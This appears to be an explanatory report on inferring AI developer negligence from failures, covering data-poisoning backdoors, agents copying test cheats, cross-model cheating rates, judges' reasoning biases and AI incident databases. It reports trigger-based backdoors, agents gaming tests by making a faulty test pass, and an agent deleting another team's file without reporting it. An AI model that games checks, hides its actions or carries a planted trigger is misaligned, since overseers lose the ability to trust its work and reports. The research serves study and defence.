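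### 250 poisoned documents

In a poisoning attack, an outsider plants documents in the training data to teach a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Language models learn from huge amounts of text from the public web, which attackers can edit.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments.

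The experiment compared each model's output with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of more than 50 meant that the output had noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The models wrote gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked even on the largest models, which had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

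For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. Under the old assumption that an attacker had to supply 0.1 percent of the data, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length. A developer that relied on the size of its data for protection was therefore following the research of the time and was not obviously careless.

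That defense no longer works after October 2025, but a poisoned output is still fairly weak evidence of negligence. Souly and colleagues made the attack more foreseeable without making it much easier to catch. They note that typical evaluations can miss such attacks because the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears. In a second experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Similar phrases did not cause the switch, so even a tester who came close to the trigger would have seen nothing unusual. Emergent misalignment is easier to catch, because ten ordinary questions can reveal it.

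A developer has more control over fine-tuning data, which often comes from its contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. A company can check its contractors' work far more easily than the web, so a poisoned fine-tuning set is stronger evidence of carelessness than a poisoned web page. Further training on clean data can also weaken a planted behavior. In the German experiment, the behavior weakened slowly, over more than a thousand training steps, and the amount depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

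### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Some causes of bad outputs arise only after a model is released. Companies increasingly run teams of AI agents, models that use tools and complete tasks with little supervision, and these agents share their work. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid tested whether cheating spreads through such teams. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that singled out test inputs. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. It cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

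Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code. An automatic check labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In a further experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

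| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna probably cheated so often even without an example because of one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

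A developer could therefore test its model carefully on single tasks and badly underestimate how often it would cheat in a team, even though the model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both settings. The company that runs the team may not be the one that trained the model, yet it writes the instructions, sets up the shared record and decides what counts as accepted. A failure can therefore be evidence that someone was careless without showing who, as with the armed stop at Kenwood.

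The model's developer still bears some responsibility, however, because training can produce a model that resists this pressure. In 84 cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. Vaid doubts that Claude found the cheat too difficult, since it identified the faulty test in each case. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Someone who compared the two companies using only one of these studies could easily blame the wrong one.

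Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest agents worked much better when the record did not label the cheat, with 20 percent of warned agents cheating, compared with 82 percent when the record labeled it as accepted.

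Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and making sure warnings reach the team before then. These precautions are a small burden compared with the harm a whole team of cheating agents could do. A company that ignores them in 2027 will have a weaker excuse than one that ignored them in the summer of 2026, before Vaid and other researchers had shown that cheating can pass between agents.

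Copying also changes how to count failures. In the chatbot calculations, each conversation failed independently. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. If 50 agents in a company's network cheat, most of them may have copied a few others, so the 50 failures are much weaker evidence than 50 independent ones.

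These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because every task was a programming problem that agents could pass only by cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70 percent compared with 32 percent), but all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule on their second problem.

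### The same test for many developers

Giving the same tasks to many developers' models shows whether a failure is common in the industry. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which it defined as breaking an explicit rule or going outside the limits of the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of 475 runs each, and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent. The true rates may be higher because the monitor can miss cases. Since every model tested cheated at least sometimes, one instance of cheating by a company's agent hardly distinguishes that company from the others.

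The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows much larger differences. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table gives some results from the tracker and Faisal's article.

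| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates are uncertain (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent), but errors of that size are too small to explain the gap between Google's best and worst results. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

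A model's cheating rate does not directly measure its developer's care. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate was almost eight times that of Gemini 4 Neon, but a company's general standards seldom change that much in the eleven weeks between the two models. Google released Flash on September 2, 2026 (Doshi and Popa, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*), and Gray Swan dates Neon to November 18. The models themselves may differ in size, training methods and training tasks. UK AISI, quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, says that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape how much a model cheats, and that raw capability is not the only factor.

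Google could still have been careless with one particular model. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity*, notes that it was Google's third Flash model in six weeks, and a rushed schedule can leave less time for testing. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so Google could not have run exactly the same ones. But at a cheating rate of 62.8 percent, Google would have had a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one cheat in just five runs on similar tasks. Either it did not run such tests, its tests were too different from Gray Swan's, or it saw the cheating and released the model anyway.

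Neon's lower rate shows that Google could build a model that cheats less, but not that it knew how in September. It may have learned later, from Flash's failures. If so, holding Flash to Neon's standard would be like blaming the gun detector's maker for missing the glove problem before anyone had noticed it.

A company can also do well on one hazard and badly on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Someone who judged Google's care only by its models' cheating rates would miss this.

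An agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash is about 79 times as likely to cheat on these tasks as one running GPT-6.2 Astra. That is the likelihood ratio for inferring which of the two models produced a cheat, not whether a developer was negligent. Estimating the ratio for negligence would require sorting the models by how carefully their companies developed them, using evidence other than the cheating rates. Suppose agents from negligent developers cheated in 24 percent of runs and agents from careful developers cheated in 8 percent. One cheat would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a 20 percent prior probability of negligence to 43 percent.

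## How people and judges reason from one failure

People who hear about an AI failure seldom know the base rate of negligence or the likelihood ratio, so they have to judge by instinct. Experiments show that many judges also rely on instinct, even when they have all the numbers.

### Judges and the falling barrel

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five common errors of reasoning. In one problem, modeled on *Byrne v. Boadle*, a barrel broke loose while workers were hoisting it into a warehouse and badly injured a passer-by. The workers did not know why it broke loose, but they agreed that either someone had secured it negligently or the rope was faulty. Government inspectors found that negligently secured barrels break loose 90 percent of the time and safely secured ones 1 percent of the time, and that the workers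 secure one barrel in 1,000 negligently. The judges were asked how likely it was that a worker's negligence caused the fall, and chose from 0–25, 26–50, 51–75 or 76–100 percent.

Out of 100,000 barrels, the workers secure 100 negligently, and 90 of those fall. They secure the other 99,900 safely, and 999 of those fall. Negligently secured barrels therefore account for 90 of the 1,089 falls, or 8.3 percent. The share is this low despite the large likelihood ratio of 90 because the prior odds against negligence were 999 to 1.

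In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), the same three researchers report that about 40 percent of the judges chose the correct range and roughly another 40 percent chose 76–100 percent, the range furthest from the correct one. A group of judges and lawyers did no better with a barrel problem at the American Bar Association's 2008 meeting. According to the ABA Journal's *‘Cognitive Traps’ Ensnare Judges Taking Instant Survey* (2008), 34 percent got it right and 36.2 percent picked the worst answer.

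Two mistakes lead to answers in the top range. A judge who commits the inverse fallacy takes the 90 percent as the answer. A judge who only neglects the base rate compares the 90 percent with the 1 percent but treats negligence and care as equally likely beforehand, which gives 90/91, or 99 percent. Guthrie and his colleagues think that most people who get such problems wrong commit the inverse fallacy, but because both answers fall in the same range, a judge's choice of range doesn't show which mistake the judge made.

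Kaye's example of a dangerous operation, in which negligent surgeons injure 90 percent of patients and careful ones injure 80 percent, would distinguish the two errors. Someone who commits the inverse fallacy would again say that a surgeon who injured a patient was 90 percent likely to be negligent. Someone who only neglects the base rate would say 0.90/1.70, or 53 percent, because they would consider that careful surgeons injure almost as many patients. The inverse fallacy is the worse mistake when judging AI failures because it leaves out how often careful developers have the same failure.

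The judges did fairly well compared with others. Guthrie and colleagues found them somewhat less prone to the inverse fallacy than lay people, and fewer than 20 percent of doctors had solved a nearly identical medical problem in an earlier study. But a judge who guessed had a one in four chance of being right. The problem also has a small flaw. The question was only about the workers' negligence, but a warehouse that hoists barrels on a faulty rope may be negligent too, and some judges may have counted that.

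People who answer too quickly also tend to find the question easy. *Blinking on the Bench* reports on 252 Florida judges who took a three-question test of whether people check their first thought. One question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but 69 percent of the judges said 10 cents. Those judges estimated on average that 91 percent of their colleagues would get the question right, while the judges who answered correctly estimated 65 percent. A person's certainty that a developer "cannot have tested this" is therefore poor evidence that the person has thought it through.

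The instinctive answer to the barrel problem is wrong mainly because the researchers made negligence so rare. If the base rate were above about 3 percent, the same likelihood ratio of 90 would make negligence more than 75 percent likely, and a judge who ignored base rates would choose the right range.

### Do people ignore base rates?

In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) argued that psychologists had overstated the fallacy. He read the published experiments as showing that people almost always give base rates some weight, and that how much depends on the task. He found that people give base rates more weight when they have learned them from experience than when they read them in a problem. An engineer who has watched fifty software releases may therefore allow for how often careful teams have bad luck, even if that engineer would get the barrel problem wrong.

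He also objected to how researchers decide which answers are wrong, because few tasks clearly fit the simple textbook calculation. In the barrel problem, the judges had to accept that workers are negligent one time in 1,000. A judge in a real trial would ask how the inspectors knew this, since workers may take more care when an inspector is watching. If the true figure were one in 50, the probability of negligence would be 65 percent. A judge who distrusts a stated base rate is right to discount it, as Keynes was when he relied on his own habits over the postmaster's figures.

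*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), one of the published replies, called Koehler's critique persuasive but said that he may have overstated it. The reply argued for keeping both laboratory experiments and Bayes's theorem as the standard. Koehler conceded in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research* (1997) that the same results look different depending on what researchers test them against. For example, two judges in five chose the right range in the barrel problem, which contradicts the claim that everyone ignores base rates, but the other three did not, which contradicts the claim that people use base rates as Bayes's theorem requires.

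Gigerenzer, in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, went further and argued that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory. Some statisticians define probability as a long-run frequency and refuse to assign a probability to a single event. On that view, "how likely is it that this barrel fell through negligence?" has no correct answer, but "how many of these 1,089 falls came from negligence?" does. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it does not help anyone judge an accident, because a court has to decide about a single barrel or chatbot.

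Gigerenzer's practical advice has held up better. He argued that people make fewer of these errors when a problem uses counts instead of probabilities. With counts, they can see directly that the 999 falls of safely secured barrels far outnumber the 90 others. But counts do not make the reasoning effortless, as one reply to a 2007 review by Barbey and Sloman points out. Even when a problem spells out which group is part of which, many people still fail to solve it.

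Wording can also change which mistake people make. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, gave undergraduates descriptions of cases in which a suspect and the criminal shared some characteristic. Some students were given the conditional probability that an innocent person would match, such as 2 percent. Others were given the percentage of the population with the characteristic. Students given the conditional probability made more errors in the prosecution's favor, while those given the percentage made more in the defense's favor.

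The same failure rate can suggest negligence or innocence depending on how it is worded, though neither wording below gives the likelihood ratio. "A properly tested model has only a 2 percent chance of failing like this" sounds like proof of bad testing, while "Of every 1,000 properly tested models, 20 fail like this" brings to mind 20 innocent developers.

### When the outcome should not count

A bad result can also lower people's opinion of a decision, even when they have enough information to judge it without knowing the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, showed this in five studies with undergraduates, who read about medical decisions or gambles that other people had made. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart bypass that kills 8 percent of patients. The patient recovered in some versions and died in others. The students rated the thinking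 behind a decision as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when things had turned out well. Students who were asked whether outcomes should affect such ratings said no, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

The first of those studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it online with 692. They registered their plan in advance and changed the design so that no participant compared good and bad outcomes. They found the effect again, in the same direction. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists the replication as successful.

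The bias is clear in these experiments because the students knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known, so they learned nothing new about the decision from the patient's death. Suppose two developers run the same safety tests, get the same results and release similar chatbots on the same day. One chatbot then recommends a fatal drug dose and the other does not. Someone who has read both test reports should rate the two release decisions equally.

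Someone who has not read the reports should think somewhat worse of the first developer, because the fatal answer is some evidence about what its report contains. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin argues that a bad outcome can be real evidence of a bad decision, and she criticizes courts for recognizing this inconsistently. The outcome matters less as evidence when there is more direct evidence about the decision, so a court that has read the reports has less reason to rely on it. Most of the public never sees a developer's test reports, so much of what looks like outcome bias in the reaction to an AI failure may be a reasonable inference from very little information.

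### Hindsight in negligence cases

Hand's test depends on how probable the harm was before it happened, but a court has to estimate that probability afterward. Once people know that an event happened, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias makes a precaution look more worthwhile than it did at the time.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured the effect with a simplified version of a real accident on the Buffalo River. One group decided whether a city should pay for bridge tenders during the coming winter. The others acted as jurors after ice had destroyed the bridge. Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes how these jurors watched a slide show in which lawyers argued about liability and the experts gave the same testimony as before the accident. For some jurors, a judge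 appeared at the end and warned that it is hard to estimate how likely an event was once you know it happened.

Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that only 24 percent of people who did not know about the accident wanted the city to hire tenders. Of those who knew about it, 56.9 percent said the city should have hired them. The group that knew also gave significantly higher estimates of the chance of a flood. The judge's warning made almost no difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56 percent found the city liable, compared with 57.7 percent of those who did not.

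In principle, someone who learns of a flood should raise their estimate of the risk a little. Suppose experts think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5 or 20 percent, an average of 12.5 percent. A flood is four times as likely under the higher figure, so after one flood the average rises to 17 percent. But the city had to decide before the flood, so whether it was negligent depends on the earlier estimate of 12.5 percent. An AI failure can likewise show that a risk was greater than anyone thought without showing that the developer should have known.

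In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. When an action ended in harm rather than a neutral result, people thought the harm had been more probable, so they judged the person more negligent. Most such studies use lay people, but *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports the effect among professional judges deciding a criminal case. Viscusi's *How Do Judges Think About Risk* also found it when almost 100 judges considered accident cases, although those judges avoided many other errors that jurors make.

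Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich got mixed results from the judges they studied. In one experiment, judges read about a prisoner who had appealed against a penalty for filing meritless claims. Each judge learned one of three outcomes of the appeal and then said which outcome had been the most likely. Among judges told that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, 81.5 percent said that upholding it had been the most likely outcome. That figure was only 40.4 percent among judges told that the court had ordered a milder penalty, and 27.8 percent among those told that it had canceled the penalty.

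In another experiment, knowing what a search had found had no clear effect on whether judges thought it was justified. The judges considered a case in which a police officer smelled what he thought was burnt methamphetamine near a parked car. Some had to decide whether to grant a warrant to search the trunk. Others learned that the officer had searched it without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, and they had to decide whether to admit this evidence. In the first group, 23.9 percent found sufficient grounds for a search, compared with 27.7 percent in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

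*Blinking on the Bench* suggests that the detailed rules on police searches helped judges resist hindsight, because judges had to work through the rules instead of asking whether the search seemed reasonable. If that is right, people would judge AI developers more fairly against a written list of the tests required at the time of release than against a general idea of reasonable care. An investigator could also adapt Kamin and Rachlinski's design by giving the developer's test plan to two groups of engineers, telling only one group about the failure, and asking both whether the plan was adequate. If most engineers in the uninformed group approve the plan, hindsight probably explains much of the informed group's criticism.

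Analyzing a risk carefully can count against a company. Viscusi (2000), in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, gave accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They penalized companies for analyzing whether a safety improvement was worth its cost, which is the comparison Hand's test calls for. State judges were less likely to expect zero risk. A developer that measures a rare failure, estimates the harm and releases its model anyway may therefore anger a jury more than one that never measured anything, even if the first developer was more careful.

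A verdict against a developer also doesn't necessarily mean that people think it was careless. In *Must Torts Be Wrongs*, Sanders, Kugler and colleagues ran four studies on accidents between strangers and found that, depending on the situation, a substantial percentage of people hold someone liable who was not negligent. Some people may think that whoever caused a loss should pay for it. A survey therefore can't measure how many people think an AI company was negligent if its only question is whether the company should pay for an accident.

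### From one AI to other AIs

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) told participants that either an algorithm or a government employee had made a mistake in a public service, such as allocating government benefits. Participants then judged another algorithm or another employee. They were more likely to expect a second algorithm to fail after the first had failed than a second employee. The researchers attributed this difference to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are, rather than to a general dislike of algorithms.

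*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found something similar for moral judgments. When an assistant behaved immorally, people thought worse of the whole group it belonged to, whether it was a chatbot or a human. A second experiment gave the assistant a name and described it simply as an AI or a human. One AI's misbehavior still made people think worse of AIs in general, but one person's misbehavior no longer affected their view of other people.

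Both studies found that people generalize more from an AI's failure than from a person's, but showing that they generalize too much would require data on how often different AI systems fail in the same ways. The comparisons also didn't measure whether participants thought the developer had been careless. Someone can expect a second algorithm to fail and still believe that both developers did their best.

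### Faults that copies share

People have good reason to generalize from one copy of a model to another. Copies of the same version have the same weights, so if a gun detector misclassifies an image in one school, it will misclassify that image in every other school that uses the same version and settings. Human guards differ in eyesight, experience and attention, so one guard's mistake shows much less about another guard.

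An example with invented figures shows how large the difference can be. Suppose half of all guards and half of all gun detectors misread 1 percent of difficult images, and the other half misread 20 percent. A guard or detector picked at random has an expected error rate of 10.5 percent. If it misreads one image, the probability that it belongs to the worse half rises to 20/21, or about 95 percent. The table gives the error rate to expect on the next difficult image. The last row assumes a 50 percent chance that the two companies' detectors share a weakness, for instance because they learned from the same pictures.

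| Who or what reads the next image | Before the mistake | After the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The same guard | 10.5% | 19% |
| Another guard, trained separately | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Another copy of the same detector | 10.5% | 19% |
| Another company's detector | 10.5% | 15% |

A second copy of a detector is therefore like the same guard on another night. People are right to trust the second copy less after the first makes a mistake, even if they would not blame one guard for another's mistake.

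The argument weakens as systems have less in common. Someone who saw the worst model in Gray Swan's tests cheat and expected the same of every AI agent would be badly wrong about the best one. But some weaknesses are shared across the industry. Every model that UK AISI tested for cheating cheated at least sometimes, and an attacker's poisoned web page can enter several companies' training data. How far to generalize depends on the cause of the failure, which the public rarely knows when the failure is first reported.

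Shared faults also affect how much care a developer owes. Suppose a check costs $50,000 and would prevent an average of $100 of harm in each school that uses a detector. Hand's test would not require the check if one school used the detector, but it would if 1,000 schools did, because the check would then prevent $100,000 of harm. A failure that would be excusable in a small product can therefore be negligent in a popular one. An employer that retrains its guards, by contrast, has to pay again for each guard.

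A human mistake may also be a momentary lapse that earlier tests would not have revealed. A detector that always gives the same result for the same image has no such lapses, and its developer could have found the mistake before the sale by testing that image or a very similar one. If the image is ordinary, the mistake is stronger evidence of poor testing than a guard's single mistake is of poor training. A chatbot's answers vary, so a critic has to repeat the question before drawing that conclusion.

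The similarity of copies favors the developer when people count failures. If 1,000 schools run the same detector and every copy flags the same kind of umbrella, the developer has made only one mistake, which caused 1,000 false alarms. Later alarms can still add to the evidence of carelessness if the developer knew about the first one and had time to fix the fault.

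## What incident databases can and cannot show

Someone who suspects a developer of carelessness can look up its other failures in a public database of AI incidents. The number of entries depends not only on how much care the developer takes, but also on how heavily people use its products, how closely journalists watch it, and what counts as an incident in the database. A company with 40 entries therefore does not necessarily take less care than a rival with 10.

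### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is modeled on aviation's shared records of accidents and near misses, which go back decades. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, credits those records with much of the improvement in aviation safety. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor argued that AI companies had no such shared records and kept repeating the same mistakes. The AIID began with more than 1,000 documents from the popular, trade and academic press. Aviation records also contain the findings of expert investigators, whereas most AIID entries rely on news articles.

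Anyone can submit a document to the AI Incident Database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most of these people submit articles they happen to read. An editor then decides whether the document describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a new incident needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials.

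The Kenwood alert meets all of these requirements because it led police to handcuff a student. Most of Baltimore County's other alerts would not, because no harm followed and no journalist wrote about them.

Whether an error counts as an incident can depend on what people do with it. When a chatbot invents a court decision, the error counts if a lawyer cites the decision in a filing, but normally doesn't if the lawyer catches it in a private draft. An incident also doesn't have to involve a malfunction. A scam that uses a cloned voice counts even if the cloning software worked as designed.

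The AI Incident Database records a system's alleged developer separately from its alleged deployer, the organization that used it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess the developer from a system's style or popularity, so some entries have no named developer. In late October 2026, AI agents run by a safety-testing firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to exploit the website of the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch's account, listed in the database under incident 1828, does not name the models or their developers because Epoch had not verified which models were involved. An entry based only on that account cannot count toward any developer's incident total.

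The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead of editors to find and classify AI incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident (it caused harm), a hazard (it could plausibly cause harm) or neither. The OECD does not independently check the articles. The monitor's entries have labels for details including the country, industry and type of harm, but no separate label for the developer.

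The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes many entries that aren't AI failures. Its ten entries for November 10, 2026 include a forecast of job losses in Germany, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data center components, and a man who used ChatGPT to forge takeover documents. Only one involves an AI system that clearly misbehaved, an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian health department website. That breach happened in June, and the news in November was that Australia would set up an AI regulator.

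The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AIID and uses language models to classify them by risk, cause and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this method. Two expert reviewers independently read the same ten incidents and rated the harm in each. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Because the reviewers' own agreement was low, this result is weak evidence that the models rate severity reliably. A claim that one company's incidents are more severe than another's therefore needs more support than the tracker's ratings.

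The table compares the three collections.

| Collection | Latest total | Who decides what counts | Naming of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 | Human editors | Separate field, filled in if a source names it |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026 | Language models | No separate field |
| MIT tracker | 1,600 incidents | AIID editors | Taken from the AIID |

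The AIID figure is the highest incident number, which can exceed the number of incidents because editors retire duplicates. The database is growing quickly. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026, and the highest number had risen by another 210 by mid-November.

### Failures that never become entries

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a failure has to pass before it appears in a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognize that an AI system was involved, and record it. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Because losses compound, the database would contain 26 percent of failures if 80 percent of those reaching each stage passed it, and 1.6 percent if half did.

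Dramatic failures are the most likely to enter an incident database. A fatal crash that a regulator investigates will almost certainly become an entry, but a credit-scoring program that quietly penalizes people from certain postcodes may never become one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly notes that slow harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. A developer whose products cause slow harm can therefore have a cleaner record than one whose products fail visibly.

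A company's fame also affects its incident count. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that media coverage overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any other company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have enormous numbers of users and get constant press attention, so their totals would probably be high even if they were unusually careful.

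Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite effects on the AIID. As the public becomes more interested in AI, journalists report more failures, but as AI becomes routine, each failure seems less newsworthy. According to the paper, the second effect is probably stronger. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that some subjects received a growing share of coverage, while coverage of others came and went or declined. A developer could therefore have more entries in a year when the press paid more attention to its kind of failure, without having become less careful.

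### What one entry counts

Entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) can represent very different amounts of harm. The AIID assigned one incident number to a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, in November 2026 without injuring anyone. It also assigned one number to a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software on more than 20,000 victims.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains why editors cannot easily decide what counts as one incident. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and some of their children went into foster care. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm began to influence decisions, and the harm to the families has no clear end. Editors could treat the scandal as one incident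 or count every family separately. Popular chatbots raise the same problem, because a small rate of false answers can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way.

The OECD's AI incident monitor sometimes splits one event into several entries. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so its software is likely to treat a later article about a lawsuit or an investigation as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

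The number of reports under one entry is also a poor measure of carelessness. When the AIID opened, its entry on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes had 18 reports. McGregor treats the number of reports as a sign of public interest, since incidents with many reports are usually more damaging, more sensational or both.

### Entries can rise while failures become less common

None of the three collections records exposure, which can be misleading, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it for the chatbot cases. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to an estimate of all US chatbot users and got about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

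They then estimated from OpenAI's published test results that the chatbot responded badly about 60 percent of the time until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year. The table shows their estimates beside the number of entries.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times as many |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
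| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of these conversations with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

By these estimates, more people received bad responses from chatbots in 2025, but each conversation was less likely to contain one. The rising number of entries makes chatbots look much more dangerous, but the falling share of conversations with bad responses is better evidence of whether developers had become more careful.

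The estimates are rough, mainly because they assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59 percent probability that use had risen while the rate of harm had fallen, and a 10 percent probability that the rate had risen. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

### Two developers

Suppose developer A has 40 entries after a billion uses of its product, and developer B has 10 after 50 million. A has four times as many entries, but B's rate is five times as high, at 200 entries per billion uses compared with A's 40.

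Even this comparison assumes that the database contains the same share of each company's failures. Dividing a company's rate of entries by the share of its failures that became entries gives an estimate of its true failure rate. The table shows what happens as those shares vary.

| Share of A's failures in the database | Share of B's failures in the database | A's failures per billion uses | B's failures per billion uses |
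|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40 | 200 |
| 10% | 10% | 400 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 400 | 20,000 |
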